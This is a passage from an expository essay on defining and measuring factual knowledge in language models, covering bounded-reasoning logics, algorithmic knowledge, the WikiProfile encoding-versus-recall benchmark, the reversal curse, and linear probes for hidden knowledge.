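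D'Agostino and Solares-Rojas later related the levels to a hierarchy of more and less capable agents. *Extending Depth-Bounded Reasoning to First-Order Logic* (D'Agostino, Larese and Modgil, 2025) applies the approach to statements with "all" and "some", which nearly any real body of facts requires.

### Belief at level 7 and level 8

Twenty years after his logic of implicit and explicit belief, Levesque helped design a logic with many levels of belief between the two. In *A Logic of Limited Belief for Reasoning with Disjunctive Information*, Liu, Lakemeyer and Levesque considered a program that answers queries from a store of facts. They noticed that "or" has two uses in such a store. It can express a rule, since "if $p$ then $q$" amounts to "not $p$, or $q$", and following rules takes little computation. It can also express incomplete information, such as "the keeper is in the tower or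 in the boathouse", which may require the program to consider each case separately. They held that the second use makes the computation unmanageable.

So their logic has a belief operator for each level, $B_0, B_1, B_2, \ldots$ Level 0 includes whatever the program can derive from definite facts by following rules. The program believes a conclusion at level $k$ if it can pick one of its "or" statements, add each alternative in turn, and believe the conclusion at level $k-1$ in every case. On the chain of implications, this gives the same result as the depth-bounded logics, with 8 at level 0 and all 36 at level 1.

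Liu and colleagues use two lists of eight statements to show how hard the reasoning can get. Each statement says that at least one of three things is true, for example that $a$ has property $P$, $e$ has property $P$, or $f$ has property $Q$. It follows from one list, but not the other, that something must have both properties, and the lists look so alike that a reader has to work to tell which is which. When the conclusion does follow, the program believes it at level 8 but not at level 7. In the worst case it has to split all eight statements, and eight three-way splits can produce up to $3^8 = 6{,}561$ combinations.

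These levels also change the closure rule, because Hintikka's axiom K fails at any fixed level above 0. A program may need one split to get $p$, a different split to get "if $p$ then $q$", and both splits to get $q$. It then believes the first two at level 1 and the third only at level 2. For simple statements $p$ and $q$, Liu and colleagues prove a version in which the costs add up:

$$B_i\,p \wedge B_j(p \rightarrow q) \rightarrow B_{i+j}\,q.$$

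This seems a more believable principle about knowers than the original. Someone who can barely see that $p$ is true, and barely see what it implies, may well fail to draw the conclusion.

Levels also give some protection against contradictions. An agent with inconsistent beliefs believes everything at level $k$ only if it can derive the contradiction at level $k$, so a conflict that takes eight splits to find doesn't make it believe everything at level 2. The conflict in Llama-3's short answers about platypuses takes no splits to find, so it would still have this effect even at level 0.

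The 2004 language cannot express beliefs about one's own beliefs. *A Logic of Limited Belief with Introspection Based on Possible Worlds* (Lakemeyer and Levesque, 2026) proposes a logic of limited belief that can express them.

### What the agent's own algorithm can answer

All of these definitions fix the rules of reasoning in advance and then ask what follows within some number of steps. Halpern, Moses and Vardi, in *Algorithmic Knowledge*, published in 1994, start from the agent's procedure. They describe an agent's state as a pair, its data and its algorithm. The algorithm takes a statement and the data, and returns "Yes", "No" or "?", where "No" means that the agent doesn't know the statement and "?" that it can't work out whether it does. The agent has algorithmic knowledge of $p$ exactly when its own algorithm answers "Yes":

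$$X_a\,p \quad\text{if and only if}\quad \text{alg}_a(p, \text{data}_a) = \text{``Yes''}.$$

Making the algorithm part of the agent's state rules out the one-line program that prints "Porto". Halpern and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which either a program that always prints "Yes" or one that always prints "No" gives the right answer about any given statement. Being able to run both programs doesn't amount to knowing the answer, because the agent would also have to know which one to use. Likewise, the one-line program prints the birthplace of A's spouse, but the language model doesn't run that program when somebody asks, and the program would also print "Porto" in reply to every other question.

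With a limit on reasoning steps, two agents with the same information can differ in what they know. In blackjack, a beginner and an expert may have seen the same cards, but the expert has a better procedure for deciding whether to draw another. An encrypted message is a more extreme case. It contains all the information about the original text, so anyone who intercepts it knows that text implicitly, but only someone with the key has an algorithm that recovers it in reasonable time.

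This definition gives up any general theory of what follows from what. Halpern and colleagues note that algorithmic knowledge has no interesting properties of its own without conditions on the algorithm. An agent may know $p$ and "$p$ implies $q$" without knowing $q$, or know a statement in one wording but not in another. It may even "know" something false, so strictly the definition describes belief. For it to describe knowledge, the algorithm must also be sound, meaning that it outputs "Yes" only when the agent's information establishes that the statement is true.

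The scheme of Halpern and colleagues includes step-counting as a special case. It covers the step-logics of Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis, in which an agent keeps a list of what it has deduced, adds to it at each tick of a clock, and knows only what is on the list. This agrees with the remark about Go that the program knows different things before and after its computation. A language model that writes as it goes works in much the same way. Each forward pass is one tick, and the token it produces becomes part of the data for the next.

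Two features of language models fit the scheme less well. First, the scheme separates data from algorithm, but in a language model the same weights hold the facts and do the reasoning. Halpern and colleagues allow some freedom here. For example, a decryption key can count as data or as part of the algorithm. One can treat the weights and the sampling method together as the algorithm, and the context as the data. Second, language models sample randomly. *Probabilistic Algorithmic Knowledge* (Halpern and Pucella, 2005) extends the framework to randomised algorithms that are sometimes wrong. It treats a "Yes" as evidence whose weight depends on how the algorithm errs, so a "Yes" from a model that answers "Yes" to almost every question is very weak evidence.

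### Kirsh's measure of explicitness

In *When is Information Explicitly Represented?* (1990), the philosopher and cognitive scientist David Kirsh argued that how explicit information is depends on how much work it takes to get it out. He considered the common intuition that information is explicit if it is written down somewhere in the system to be confused. The expressions "5", "the fifth root of 3,125" and "the 17th root of 762,939,453,125" all determine the same number, but each represents it less explicitly than the one before.

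The measure depends on who does the extracting. Someone who has memorised the powers of 5 can recall the 17th root at once, while everyone else has to calculate it. For the same reason, text can be fully visible and still not be explicit. "Police police police police police" is a grammatical English sentence about police who are policed by other police, but most readers need a good deal of time to see that it means anything.

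This criterion depends only on how much work it takes to get a fact, without reference to reasoning steps or logic. Unlike the step counts, it therefore applies equally to facts the system has to derive and facts it has stored but can't easily find. However, it doesn't yet specify how to measure that work. Applying it to a language model requires choosing a measure, such as layers, tokens or attempts, and that choice could again change which facts count as explicit.

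### Finding the fact and finding the derivation

The bounded sets count every fact in $K(0)$ as taking no reasoning steps, however hard it is to retrieve. A printed telephone directory, for example, is sorted by name, so finding a person's number is quick, but finding the name for a given number means reading from the beginning. Both questions have depth 0 because the directory contains both answers. A language model may likewise have stored a fact and fail to produce it when asked.

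Recall errors can also look like a limit on reasoning steps. Suppose a model recalls each link in the chain of lighthouses with probability 0.9, independently, and never makes a mistake in joining them. It will get a fact that spans four links right about 66% of the time ($0.9^4$), and the fact that spans all eight about 43% of the time. A tester who saw only these scores might conclude that the model runs out of reasoning steps, even though all its errors come from recall.

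There are two ways to fix this. The first is to restrict $K(0)$ to facts that the model reliably produces when asked directly, which makes it a set of explicit knowledge and leaves failures of recall for separate study. The second is to assign each stored fact its own retrieval effort and count that effort toward the limit along with the reasoning steps. The second is closer to Kirsh's idea and probably closer to the truth, but nobody has a list of how much effort each fact in a language model takes to retrieve. The first needs only a set of single-fact questions, which a tester can ask before any harder ones.

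Search is a more serious difficulty. If $q$ belongs to $K(1)$, a one-step derivation of it exists, but a reasoner still has to find that derivation. The questions "In which city was the spouse of A born?" and "Whose spouse was born in Porto?" can both be answered by joining the same two stored facts in one step. The first question names A, which gives the model a starting point. For the second, the model has to find everyone it knows of who was born in Porto and then look for their spouses, and it may have to go through a great many people to do either. With a million stored facts, there are about $10^{12}$ ordered pairs that a step might try to join, and nearly all of them are useless.

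A short derivation can be hard to find, and encryption is again the extreme case. The derivation only has to state two numbers, check that they multiply to give a large one, and use them to decrypt the message, but the entire difficulty is finding those two numbers. Similarly, under the theorem about unrestricted assumptions, a proof can have depth 1 and still depend on intermediate statements that nobody would think of.

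Algorithmic knowledge avoids this because it counts an answer as known only if the agent's own procedure produces it. But then we can learn what an agent knows only by running it. We can't predict which questions should be harder, or explain why the agent failed on one and not another. It makes sense to use both definitions when studying a model, sorting questions by depth with $K(d)$ and then counting how many the model answers correctly at each depth. The questions at each depth should also be chosen to require similar amounts of search.

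### Known at depth d

Any particular bound still seems arbitrary. If each step adds one link and the bound is 3, the model knows that lighthouse 1 is older than lighthouse 5 but doesn't know that it is older than lighthouse 6. It is hard to see an important difference between the two cases. No level is special in any of the formal systems either. D'Agostino and colleagues leave it to the system's designer to choose the permitted material to suit the intended use. A machine's design may also impose a limit, as a transformer's fixed number of layers does when the model has to answer at once, but how many steps of reasoning fit into those layers is a separate question.

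The best reply is to do without a cut-off. We can define the depth of a fact as the smallest $d$ for which it is in $K(d)$, and say that the fact is known at depth $d$. The age of lighthouse 1 relative to lighthouse 5 is then known at depth 3, and relative to lighthouse 6 at depth 4. Knowledge of this kind comes in degrees, as height does, and we can compare heights without deciding where "tall" begins. Kirsh's criterion has the same form. *Explicitness with psychological ground* (1998) also treats explicitness as a continuous dimension, but keeps some requirements on how the system stores the information.

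The depth of a fact depends only on the stored facts and the rule, so it is the same for two models with the same stored facts. One model may still answer deeper questions more reliably. For example, one might answer 95% of questions correctly at depth 0, 60% at depth 1 and 10% at depth 2, while the other answers 95%, 90% and 85%. Unlike the unbounded definition, the graded notion can describe this difference. It would also describe the improvement if the first model's scores rose to match the second's once it was allowed to write out its reasoning.

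Anyone who reports a question's depth also has to state the rule for counting steps. The four-hop questions that Yao and colleagues gave their small networks have depth 3 if each step adds one stored link, but depth 2 if a step can join any two facts. The rule also affects how we expect difficulty to grow. Doubling the number of hops should take about twice as many steps if a model works through the chain one link at a time, but only one more step if it can join longer pieces in parallel. A model's designers don't directly choose which method it uses, so an experimenter has to find out.

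## How do evaluators decide from its answers that a model knows a fact?

To sort questions by depth, evaluators start with a list of facts that the model produces when asked directly. The quickest way to make the list is to ask one question per fact, take one answer, and mark it right or wrong. Many published measures of factual accuracy use only this method.

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) uses the example "Which famous band played their first gig at the Boardwalk club?" The answer is Oasis. A model that answers correctly may have stored the fact, or it may have stored only that the Boardwalk was a club in Manchester and guessed a famous Manchester band. A model that answers incorrectly may not have stored the fact, or it may have failed to recall it, and a change of wording alone can turn a right answer into a wrong one. Fierro and colleagues point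 out that a model may complete "The capital of Germany is" with Berlin and "The city which is the capital of Germany is called" with Hamburg. The usual fill-in-the-blank test would credit this model with knowing the capital, because it requires a correct answer to only one wording.

### Asking the same question many times

Since models sample their answers, a single wrong answer may also be bad luck. Repeating the question helps with this. A common summary is pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. If each answer is right with probability $p$, then pass@k is $1-(1-p)^k$. The tester doesn't know $p$, so they draw $n$ answers, count the $c$ correct ones, and calculate

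$$\text{pass@}k \approx 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

The fraction is the share of possible sets of $k$ answers, chosen from the $n$, that contain no correct one. If 2 of 8 answers are correct, 15 of the 70 possible sets of four contain only wrong answers. The estimate of pass@4 is therefore $1 - 15/70$, or about 0.79, while pass@1 is 0.25.

This estimator comes from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), which also warns against the more obvious method of putting the observed success rate into $1-(1-p)^k$. That method would give 0.68 in the example, and it is too low on average. For instance, a model that is right half the time has a true pass@2 of 0.75. If a tester draws two answers from it, the obvious method gives 0 when both are wrong, 0.75 when one is right and 1 when both are right, which averages 0.625. The paper's estimator gives 0, 1 and 1, which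 averages 0.75.

One working program in a hundred attempts can be useful, because the tester can run them all and see which one works. *CodeGen* (2022), for example, used 200 samples per task and checked them with automated tests. Someone who asks for a birthplace usually has no such check. Pass@k also rewards guessing. A model that picks at random from 100 plausible cities has a pass@1 of 1% and a pass@100 of 63%. A better test of factual knowledge is whether the model is right most of the time.

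### Encoded for some prompt, known for every question

Calderon and colleagues do this, and they also score facts instead of single questions. Each fact in their benchmark, WikiProfile, links two entities in a Wikipedia passage. One passage is about Love and Money, a Scottish band formed by three former members of Friends Again and the bassist Bobby Paterson. A direct question asks for the entity that comes second in the passage, here the bassist's name. A reverse question asks which band Paterson formed with the three others.

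They ask each question eight times. A second language model marks each reply as correct, incorrect, partly correct or impossible to judge, and the question's grade is the share of correct replies among those marked correct or incorrect:

$$g(q) = \frac{c_q}{c_q + i_q}.$$

A model passes a question if this grade is above 0.5. (A model that gave one right answer and refused seven times would score 1, but replies outside the two main categories were rare.)

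To test whether a model encodes a fact, Calderon and colleagues imitate the text it probably learned the fact from. They give it the passage up to the point where the second entity appears and let it continue. Models tuned for conversation may continue in some other reasonable way, so a second prompt keeps the passage but ends with the direct question. To test whether the model knows the fact, they ask without the passage: two direct questions and two reverse ones, with one of each pair close to Wikipedia's wording and the other phrased as a person might ask it. If $E_f$ is the set of two encoding prompts for fact $f$ and $Q_f$ the set of four questions, the definitions are

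$$\text{encoded: } \exists q \in E_f,\ g(q) > 0.5 \qquad\qquad \text{known: } \forall q \in Q_f,\ g(q) > 0.5.$$

So passing one encoding prompt is enough for a fact to be encoded, whereas a known fact needs a pass on all four questions.

The models answer the knowledge questions both with and without thinking. They complete the encoding prompts only without it, because a model that could write first might work out the missing name from other facts and appear to have stored it. The combinations give five profiles. The last three columns show the percentage of facts with each profile in three of the models.

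| Profile | Encoded | Known without thinking | Known with thinking | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding failure | No | No | No | 1.6 | 4.0 | 23.1 |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | No | 10.9 | 12.2 | 31.6 |
| Direct recall | Yes | Yes | Either | 72.2 | 61.6 | 36.2 |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | No | Yes | 14.9 | 21.5 | 8.6 |
| Inference without encoding | No | No | Yes | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

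In less than 0.5% of cases, a model knew a fact without thinking but did not encode it. Calderon and colleagues attributed these cases to noise and excluded them.

An automated pipeline around Gemini 2.5 Pro built the benchmark from 10,000 Wikipedia pages. It looked for names, dates and other entities that the preceding text determines uniquely but that a reader couldn't easily guess. It then wrote the questions, used Google Search to find any with more than one defensible answer, and discarded a fact if any of its questions failed this check. Of 5,000 candidate facts, 2,150 remained. Thirteen models answered ten prompts per fact, including four multiple-choice versions, giving about 4.5 million replies. Gemini 2.5 Pro also graded the replies. A grader based on GPT-5 agreed with it on 98.2% of a sample of 4,160, which is evidence against a bias towards Google's models.

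### Full shelves

Calderon and colleagues report that the strongest models, GPT-5 and the two Gemini 3 models, encoded 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall 25–33% of facts without thinking (26–34% in another passage of the paper). With thinking, they still failed to recall 11–12%.

In models with a trained thinking mode, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that a model encoded but did not know directly. Gemma 3 27B, which has no such mode and was only instructed to reason step by step, recovered about a fifth, judging by the profiles in the table. Thinking mostly made the models trained for it more consistently correct. The Gemma models more often got at least one of the eight answers right, but less often got nearly all of them right.

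For facts that a model did not encode, thinking recovered less than 20%. Calderon and colleagues take this difference as evidence that thinking mainly helps a model reach what it has stored. But the two groups don't start equally close to counting as known. An encoded fact can fail to count as known because the model gets one of the four questions wrong, and thinking then has to correct only that answer. When a model fails even with the Wikipedia passage in front of it, thinking probably has more to correct.

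Model size seems to improve access to stored facts more than Calderon and colleagues allow. They compare the four Gemma 3 models, from 1 billion to 27 billion weights, and conclude that scaling up increases what a model stores without necessarily improving its access to it. The share of all facts that the model fails to encode falls from 85% to 23%, while the share it encodes but can't directly recall rises from 13% to 40%. But the second share can rise even as access improves, because the larger models encode far more facts. By the same figures, the share of encoded facts that the model can directly recall rises with each increase in size, from about 6% to 24%, 37% and 47%.

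Popularity had a much larger effect on recall than on encoding. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least-visited fifth of their Wikipedia pages with facts from the most-visited fifth. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones. It directly recalled 63.3% of the encoded rare facts and 84.6% of the encoded popular ones. Thinking added 20.1 points for the rare facts and 11.3 for the popular ones, which narrowed the gap. Earlier researchers had usually attributed poor scores on obscure facts to a lack of storage capacity. That still looks right for small models, but when the strongest models miss obscure facts in this benchmark, it is mostly because they fail to recall facts they have stored. Page views are only a rough measure of how often a fact appears in training text, and even the rarest facts here come from subjects with their own Wikipedia page.

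### The reversal curse and the multiple-choice test

The reverse questions in WikiProfile come from an older finding. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-3 further on invented facts, such as that Uriah Hawthorne composed "Abyssal Melodies". When the training text put the description before the name, the largest GPT-3 model produced the name from the description 96.7% of the time. When the name came first, the model never produced it from the description, and gave the correct name no more probability than a random one, even though the training text included 30 rewordings of each fact.

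Berglund and colleagues found a milder version with real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent (for example, Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer) 79% of the time. Given the parent, it named the celebrity child only 33% of the time, even counting one correct answer in ten attempts as a success. They called the pattern a basic failure of logical deduction in training. GPT-4 had no trouble reversing a statement in its context, so the problem isn't a failure to understand the logic.

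In WikiProfile, the gap between the directions is much smaller. GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 82.9% of the facts it encoded and both reverse questions for 74%. This may be because text about real people and bands often states a fact in both orders. Thinking reduced the gap from 9 points to 2. When the questions were multiple choice with four options, no model did clearly worse on the reverse questions, and nine of the thirteen did better on them.

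Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have stored the link in both directions and have trouble only with recalling it in one of them. They argue that if the link were missing, the models should fail the reverse question in any format.

Choosing the right answer to a multiple-choice question doesn't show that a model can recall it from the question alone, because the options put the answer into the context. Someone with a phone number and four possible names can easily find the owner in a printed directory by looking up each name. Likewise, if a model is asked which band a bassist played in and "Love and Money" is among the options, it can recall that band's bassist and compare him with the one in the question.

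In *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024) found strong signs that models do this. They trained several models on the same kind of invented biographies, then asked them for the name that fits a description. The table shows Llama 3 8B's scores. Random guessing would score 25% on the multiple-choice test.

| Order in the training text | Open question | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
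| Name first, then description | 2.7% | 78.3% |
| Description first, then name | 86.1% | 31.4% |

In the first row, the model can recognise names it can't produce, which matches WikiProfile. In the second, it can produce names it can barely pick out of a list. Forward lookup explains both rows, because each option is a name and the model can get from a name to a description only if it learned them in that order. When Lin and colleagues asked models to write down the relevant fact before choosing, most of the facts the models wrote began with a name, even when the question gave only the description. So a model may pass a multiple-choice question when it couldn't recall the answer even with a little more help, or fail one when it does have the fact.

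It is also unclear whether the two directions are one fact. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, found that training methods overcame the reversal curse only when they made the model predict the first entity as well as the second. Even then, the model's internal states suggested that it had stored two separate entries. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) also finds that success depends on what the model has to predict, with nearly identical accuracy in the two directions once training showed facts in both orders. The curse isn't a fixed limit of the architecture, since Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, raised a one-billion-weight model's accuracy on reversed facts from near zero to 50% by changing its training data.

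If a model stores a fact as two entries, one for each direction, some of WikiProfile's recall failures are really encoding failures. Both encoding prompts test only the forward direction, because the passage usually gives away the answer to the reverse question. A model that had stored only the forward entry would pass the encoding test but fail the reverse questions, so it would count as unable to recall a fact it encodes.

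Reversing a question can also change its content. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) notes that swapping the two entities doesn't always give a valid reverse question. Calderon and colleagues had this problem with a film that premiered at the 18th Rome Film Festival. Many films could have premiered there, so their reverse question adds the director's name, and a model might identify the film from that name without using the premiere.

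### How much of the gap is in the definitions?

A model counts as encoding a fact if it passes at least one of two prompts, but it counts as knowing the fact only if it passes all four questions. This difference alone would produce a gap between encoding and knowledge. A model with a 90% chance of passing any prompt, with or without the passage and independently each time, would pass at least one encoding prompt for 99% of facts and all four questions for 66%. An evaluator would report that the model can't recall a third of the facts it encodes, although the passage makes no difference to its chance of passing.

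Real results aren't independent in this way, since a model that can answer one wording can usually answer another. But the published figures allow a rough check. GPT-5 passed all four questions for about 65% of the facts it encoded, leaving 35% that it failed. It passed the two direct questions for 82.9%, so it failed about 17% in the forward direction. It recalled the remaining 18% in the direction of the Wikipedia passage and missed them only in reverse. About half of GPT-5's recall failures therefore come from requiring both directions.

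Calderon and colleagues found that their main conclusions held when they replaced the threshold of 0.5 with other values, up to 0.99. They also found no significant difference between the two phrasings of each question in 104 statistical tests. Neither check tests the "for some" and "for all" rules. The phrasing tests compare overall success rates, so they can't show whether two phrasings that each fail on 10% of facts fail on the same ones.

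The encoding test has a different weakness, because its passage may let a model infer the answer. The text about Love and Money names the other three members and what they played, so a model that half remembers a few Scottish musicians can rule those three out. *From Storage to Access* (2026) describes a similar problem with methods that prompt a model to recall stored facts, because the effect of recall is hard to separate from that of reasoning. Calderon and colleagues filtered out guessable answers and kept thinking off. Gemma 3 1B passed the encoding test for only 14% of facts, so the passages don't simply give the answers away. But a larger model guesses better and may combine some facts without writing anything. An evaluator could measure this by giving models similar passages about invented people, or about events after their training ended. Any correct answers would be guesses, so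 the evaluator could subtract that success rate from the encoding test's results.

The fairest comparison in WikiProfile is between the direct question with the passage and the same question without it. The question's direction and wording stay nearly the same, and each version needs only one pass, so any drop in accuracy comes from removing the passage. The model could still be missing clues from the passage as well as failing to recall the fact.

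### One token of help

Two experiments from October 2026 approach the distinction between storage and recall differently. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) replaced the passage with a much smaller hint. They started the model's reply with the first token of the correct answer and let the model continue. Across 16 open models, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on three sets of English trivia questions, counting only answers of at least two tokens. A random first token lowered accuracy in every model, and a plausible but wrong one lowered it in checks on Llama 3.1.

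Giving a model even one token of the answer can reveal a lot. If the token is "Bobby", the model has the bassist's first name and may guess the rest. Sok and colleagues accept that a corrected answer doesn't by itself show that the model had stored the fact, so they added a control. In cases where the correct first token was not among the model's leading candidates, they compared it with a wrong token that the model had rated equally likely and that began the same type of answer. The models continued more confidently from the correct token. This is better evidence of storage than the corrections alone, because a model that was only guessing should be no more confident after the correct token than after the wrong one. The models rarely found the correct start without help, though. Having them search over possible first characters hardly raised accuracy, because they ranked wrong answers they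 had begun themselves above the correct ones.

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, ruled out guessing by using invented facts. They trained two copies of a small model in two stages. In the first stage, one copy saw made-up countries and capitals only in sentences like "The capital of A is B", while the other also saw them in questions, dialogues and other formats. In the second stage, both copies received identical training on 1,000 new capitals, all in plain sentences. Both could then complete "The capital of X is" almost perfectly. When the prompt was "- Capital of X:", a format neither had seen, the first copy scored 0.0% and the second 97.7%.

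Both copies had clearly stored the new capitals, so the first copy's problem was recall. Training it for four times as long on the new facts didn't help. But in a version of the experiment with five kinds of fact, ending the prompt with "is" instead of a colon raised its score on capitals from 0.2% to 81.4%. The second copy had learned how to respond to such formats before training on the new facts. That first stage of training still helped, though less, when all the capitals in it were wrong.

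A model this small, trained this uniformly, is much more sensitive to format than GPT-5 is to a natural rephrasing, so the size of the effect is weak evidence about WikiProfile. The effect still shows that a model can store a fact and produce it for one request but not for another with the same meaning.

Ordinary training for a specialised job may cause similar losses. In *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026), further training on a specialist subject lowered a model's score on open trivia questions from 65% to 44%, while its scores on two multiple-choice tests barely changed. This comparison is only suggestive because the multiple-choice tests ask about different facts. Lin and colleagues' results are also a reason not to treat multiple choice as a neutral measure of what the model still knows.

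### Choosing a test for questions with several hops

The encoding test requires turning thinking off, which outsiders can't do on models such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. They also can't look for stored facts in these models' internal states, because the companies don't give them access to the weights. For models where thinking can be turned off, the right test depends on what the evaluator wants to find out.

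To test whether a model can combine two facts to work out where A's spouse, B, was born, a tester should first ask "Who is A's spouse?" and "In which city was B born?", several times each, without thinking, and keep only the cases where the model is usually right on both. The model doesn't need to be able to name a person born in Porto for this test, so WikiProfile's rule for knowledge would exclude facts that the model could have used. Its rule for encoding is too loose, because it would include facts that the model produces only after reading a hundred words of Wikipedia and may not recall in the middle of a two-hop question.

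## What can a model's internal states show about what it knows?

A wrong answer doesn't show whether a model lacks a fact or fails to recall it. Researchers who have the model's weights can look for evidence in its hidden states, the vectors it computes in each layer. They usually do this with probes, such as the small classifiers that Yao and colleagues used to find bridge entities in their four-hop model.

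### How to train a probe

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model's hidden states differ between right and wrong answers. The researcher collects questions with one right and one wrong answer each, for example "Who wrote *Emma*?" with "Jane Austen" and "Charlotte Brontë". The model reads each question together with one of its answers, and the researcher records the vector at the last position in one of the layers. In a small open model, this is a list of a few thousand numbers. A classifier then learns to predict from the vector whether the answer was right. The simplest kind is linear:

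$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b).$$

Here $h$ is the hidden state, $w$ holds one adjustable weight for each number in it, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ converts the total into a probability. Training changes only $w$ and $b$, not the language model. The researcher trains a probe for every layer, uses a second set of questions to choose the layer that works best, and measures accuracy on a third set, about facts that the probe hasn't seen.

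The third set matters because a probe with thousands of weights can memorise the labels of a few thousand examples. But high accuracy on unseen facts doesn't show that the model represented the answers, because the probe may have computed them itself.

### When the probe does the work

Suppose a model has read nothing about the ages of nine lighthouses, which are numbered here from oldest to youngest but have ordinary names in the text the model reads. When the model reads "lighthouse 3 is older than lighthouse 7", its hidden state represents the two names and their order, but not which lighthouse is older. A researcher now trains a linear probe on the eight neighbouring pairs, in both orders, with the labels "true" and "false". To get these right, the probe has to give lighthouse 1 a higher weight than lighthouse 2, lighthouse 2 a higher weight than lighthouse 3, and so on. The same weights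 then give the right answer for the other 28 pairs. The probe has learned the whole order from the labels, but a researcher who sees its perfect accuracy on pairs outside the training set could wrongly conclude that the model had derived those facts.

A probe's accuracy is weaker evidence about the model when the probe can do more computation itself. If a hidden state represents two numbers, for example, a probe with several layers might learn to multiply them, so its success at predicting the product would not show that the model had multiplied them.

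Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They studied probes that read grammatical properties, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb, from the hidden states of ELMo, an early language model. For each real task they made a control task, which gives every word in the vocabulary a random label. "Lighthouse" might get label 12 wherever it occurs. Nothing in the model's training could have prepared it for these labels, so a probe that predicts them must have memorised which word gets which. A good probe is selective, meaning that it does well on the real task and badly on the control:

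$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

The lighthouse probe has zero selectivity by the same measure. If the researcher shuffles the ages at random and trains a new probe on the new neighbouring pairs, the new probe does just as well as the original.

Hewitt and Liang found that popular probes for ELMo were not selective. Some ways of limiting a probe's capacity improved selectivity, but dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, did little for multi-layer probes. Probes on ELMo's first layer identified parts of speech slightly more accurately than probes on its second, but the second-layer probes were much more selective. This is probably because the first layer stays closer to the identity of each word, which makes memorising easier.

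A linear probe can't detect information that the model stores in a more complicated form, even if later layers use that information easily. So when a simple probe fails, the information may be missing, or it may be stored in a form that the probe can't detect.

### Ranking the right answer first

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, used a linear probe to test whether models hold more factual knowledge than they express. They needed a definition of knowledge that applies to hidden states and outputs alike, and chose the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. Let $S(q,a)$ be any function that uses the model to score answer $a$ to question $q$. The model's knowledge of the fact, relative to $S$, is the share of pairs of one right and one plausible wrong answer in which the right one scores higher:

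$$R_S(q) = \frac{\text{number of pairs with } S(q, a_{\text{right}}) > S(q, a_{\text{wrong}})}{\text{number of pairs}}.$$

The full definition averages this over every wording of the question. A score of 1 means every right answer ranks above every wrong one, which counts as perfect knowledge under this definition.

An external scoring function may use only the probabilities that the model gives to tokens. An internal one may also use hidden states. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of $n$ facts if some internal function $T$ beats every function in the set $E$ of external ones by a margin $\Delta$, large enough to exclude chance:

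$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} R_T(q_i) \;>\; \max_{S \in E}\, \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} R_S(q_i) + \Delta.$$

Taken literally, this condition could never hold, because some external function happens to put every right answer first, much like the one-line program that prints "Porto". Gekhman and colleagues rule out functions tuned on the test facts, and in practice they compare the probe with three standard external functions. The first is the probability that the model generates the answer, and the second is that probability adjusted for the answer's length. The third is the probability of a yes when the model is shown the question with a proposed answer and asked whether it is correct.

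They tested three small open models, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, on about 1,700 questions. The questions covered four relations whose answers are hard to guess: who someone is married to, which company makes a product, which label represents a musician, and who wrote a book. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question, and another language model marked each one right or wrong. If the samples didn't include the right answer from Wikidata, a public database of facts, they added it. They used only one wording per question to limit the computation.

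One question was "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a bus from Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. The table gives Gemma's scores for six answers, which form eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer.

| Answer | Right? | Probability of generating it | Probability of judging it correct | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | About 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
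| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | About 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | About 0 | About 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs in the right order | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

The probe has perfect knowledge here under the definition, although it gives even "Volvo Buses" a probability below one half. Used as a yes-or-no classifier with the usual cut-off, it would reject all six answers.

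The probe beat the best external function for every combination of model and relation. The average relative gap was 40%, which would be a rise from 0.50 to 0.70, for example. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. Asking the model to judge an answer was always the best external method, and it worked especially well with Llama. So even without a probe, these models recognise many right answers that they are unlikely to generate.

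In 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong, so these facts would count as unknown even under pass@1,000. The probe still ranked the right answer from Wikidata above every wrong candidate in 9% of all questions, or about one in six of those where every sample had failed. The share fell to 7.2% when Gekhman and colleagues counted only cases where no correct answer appeared in any wording and the model gave the right one a probability below 1%. Chance explains little of this, since the spouse questions drew more than 200 different answers each on average, and a random ranking would seldom put the right one first.

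This limits what repeated sampling can achieve. On average, the models' most likely answers were right 21.2% of the time. Choosing the answer the probe scored highest among the 1,000 samples raised this to 23.7%. If the right answer had always been among the candidates, this method would have been right 32.0% of the time.

### What the labels taught the probe

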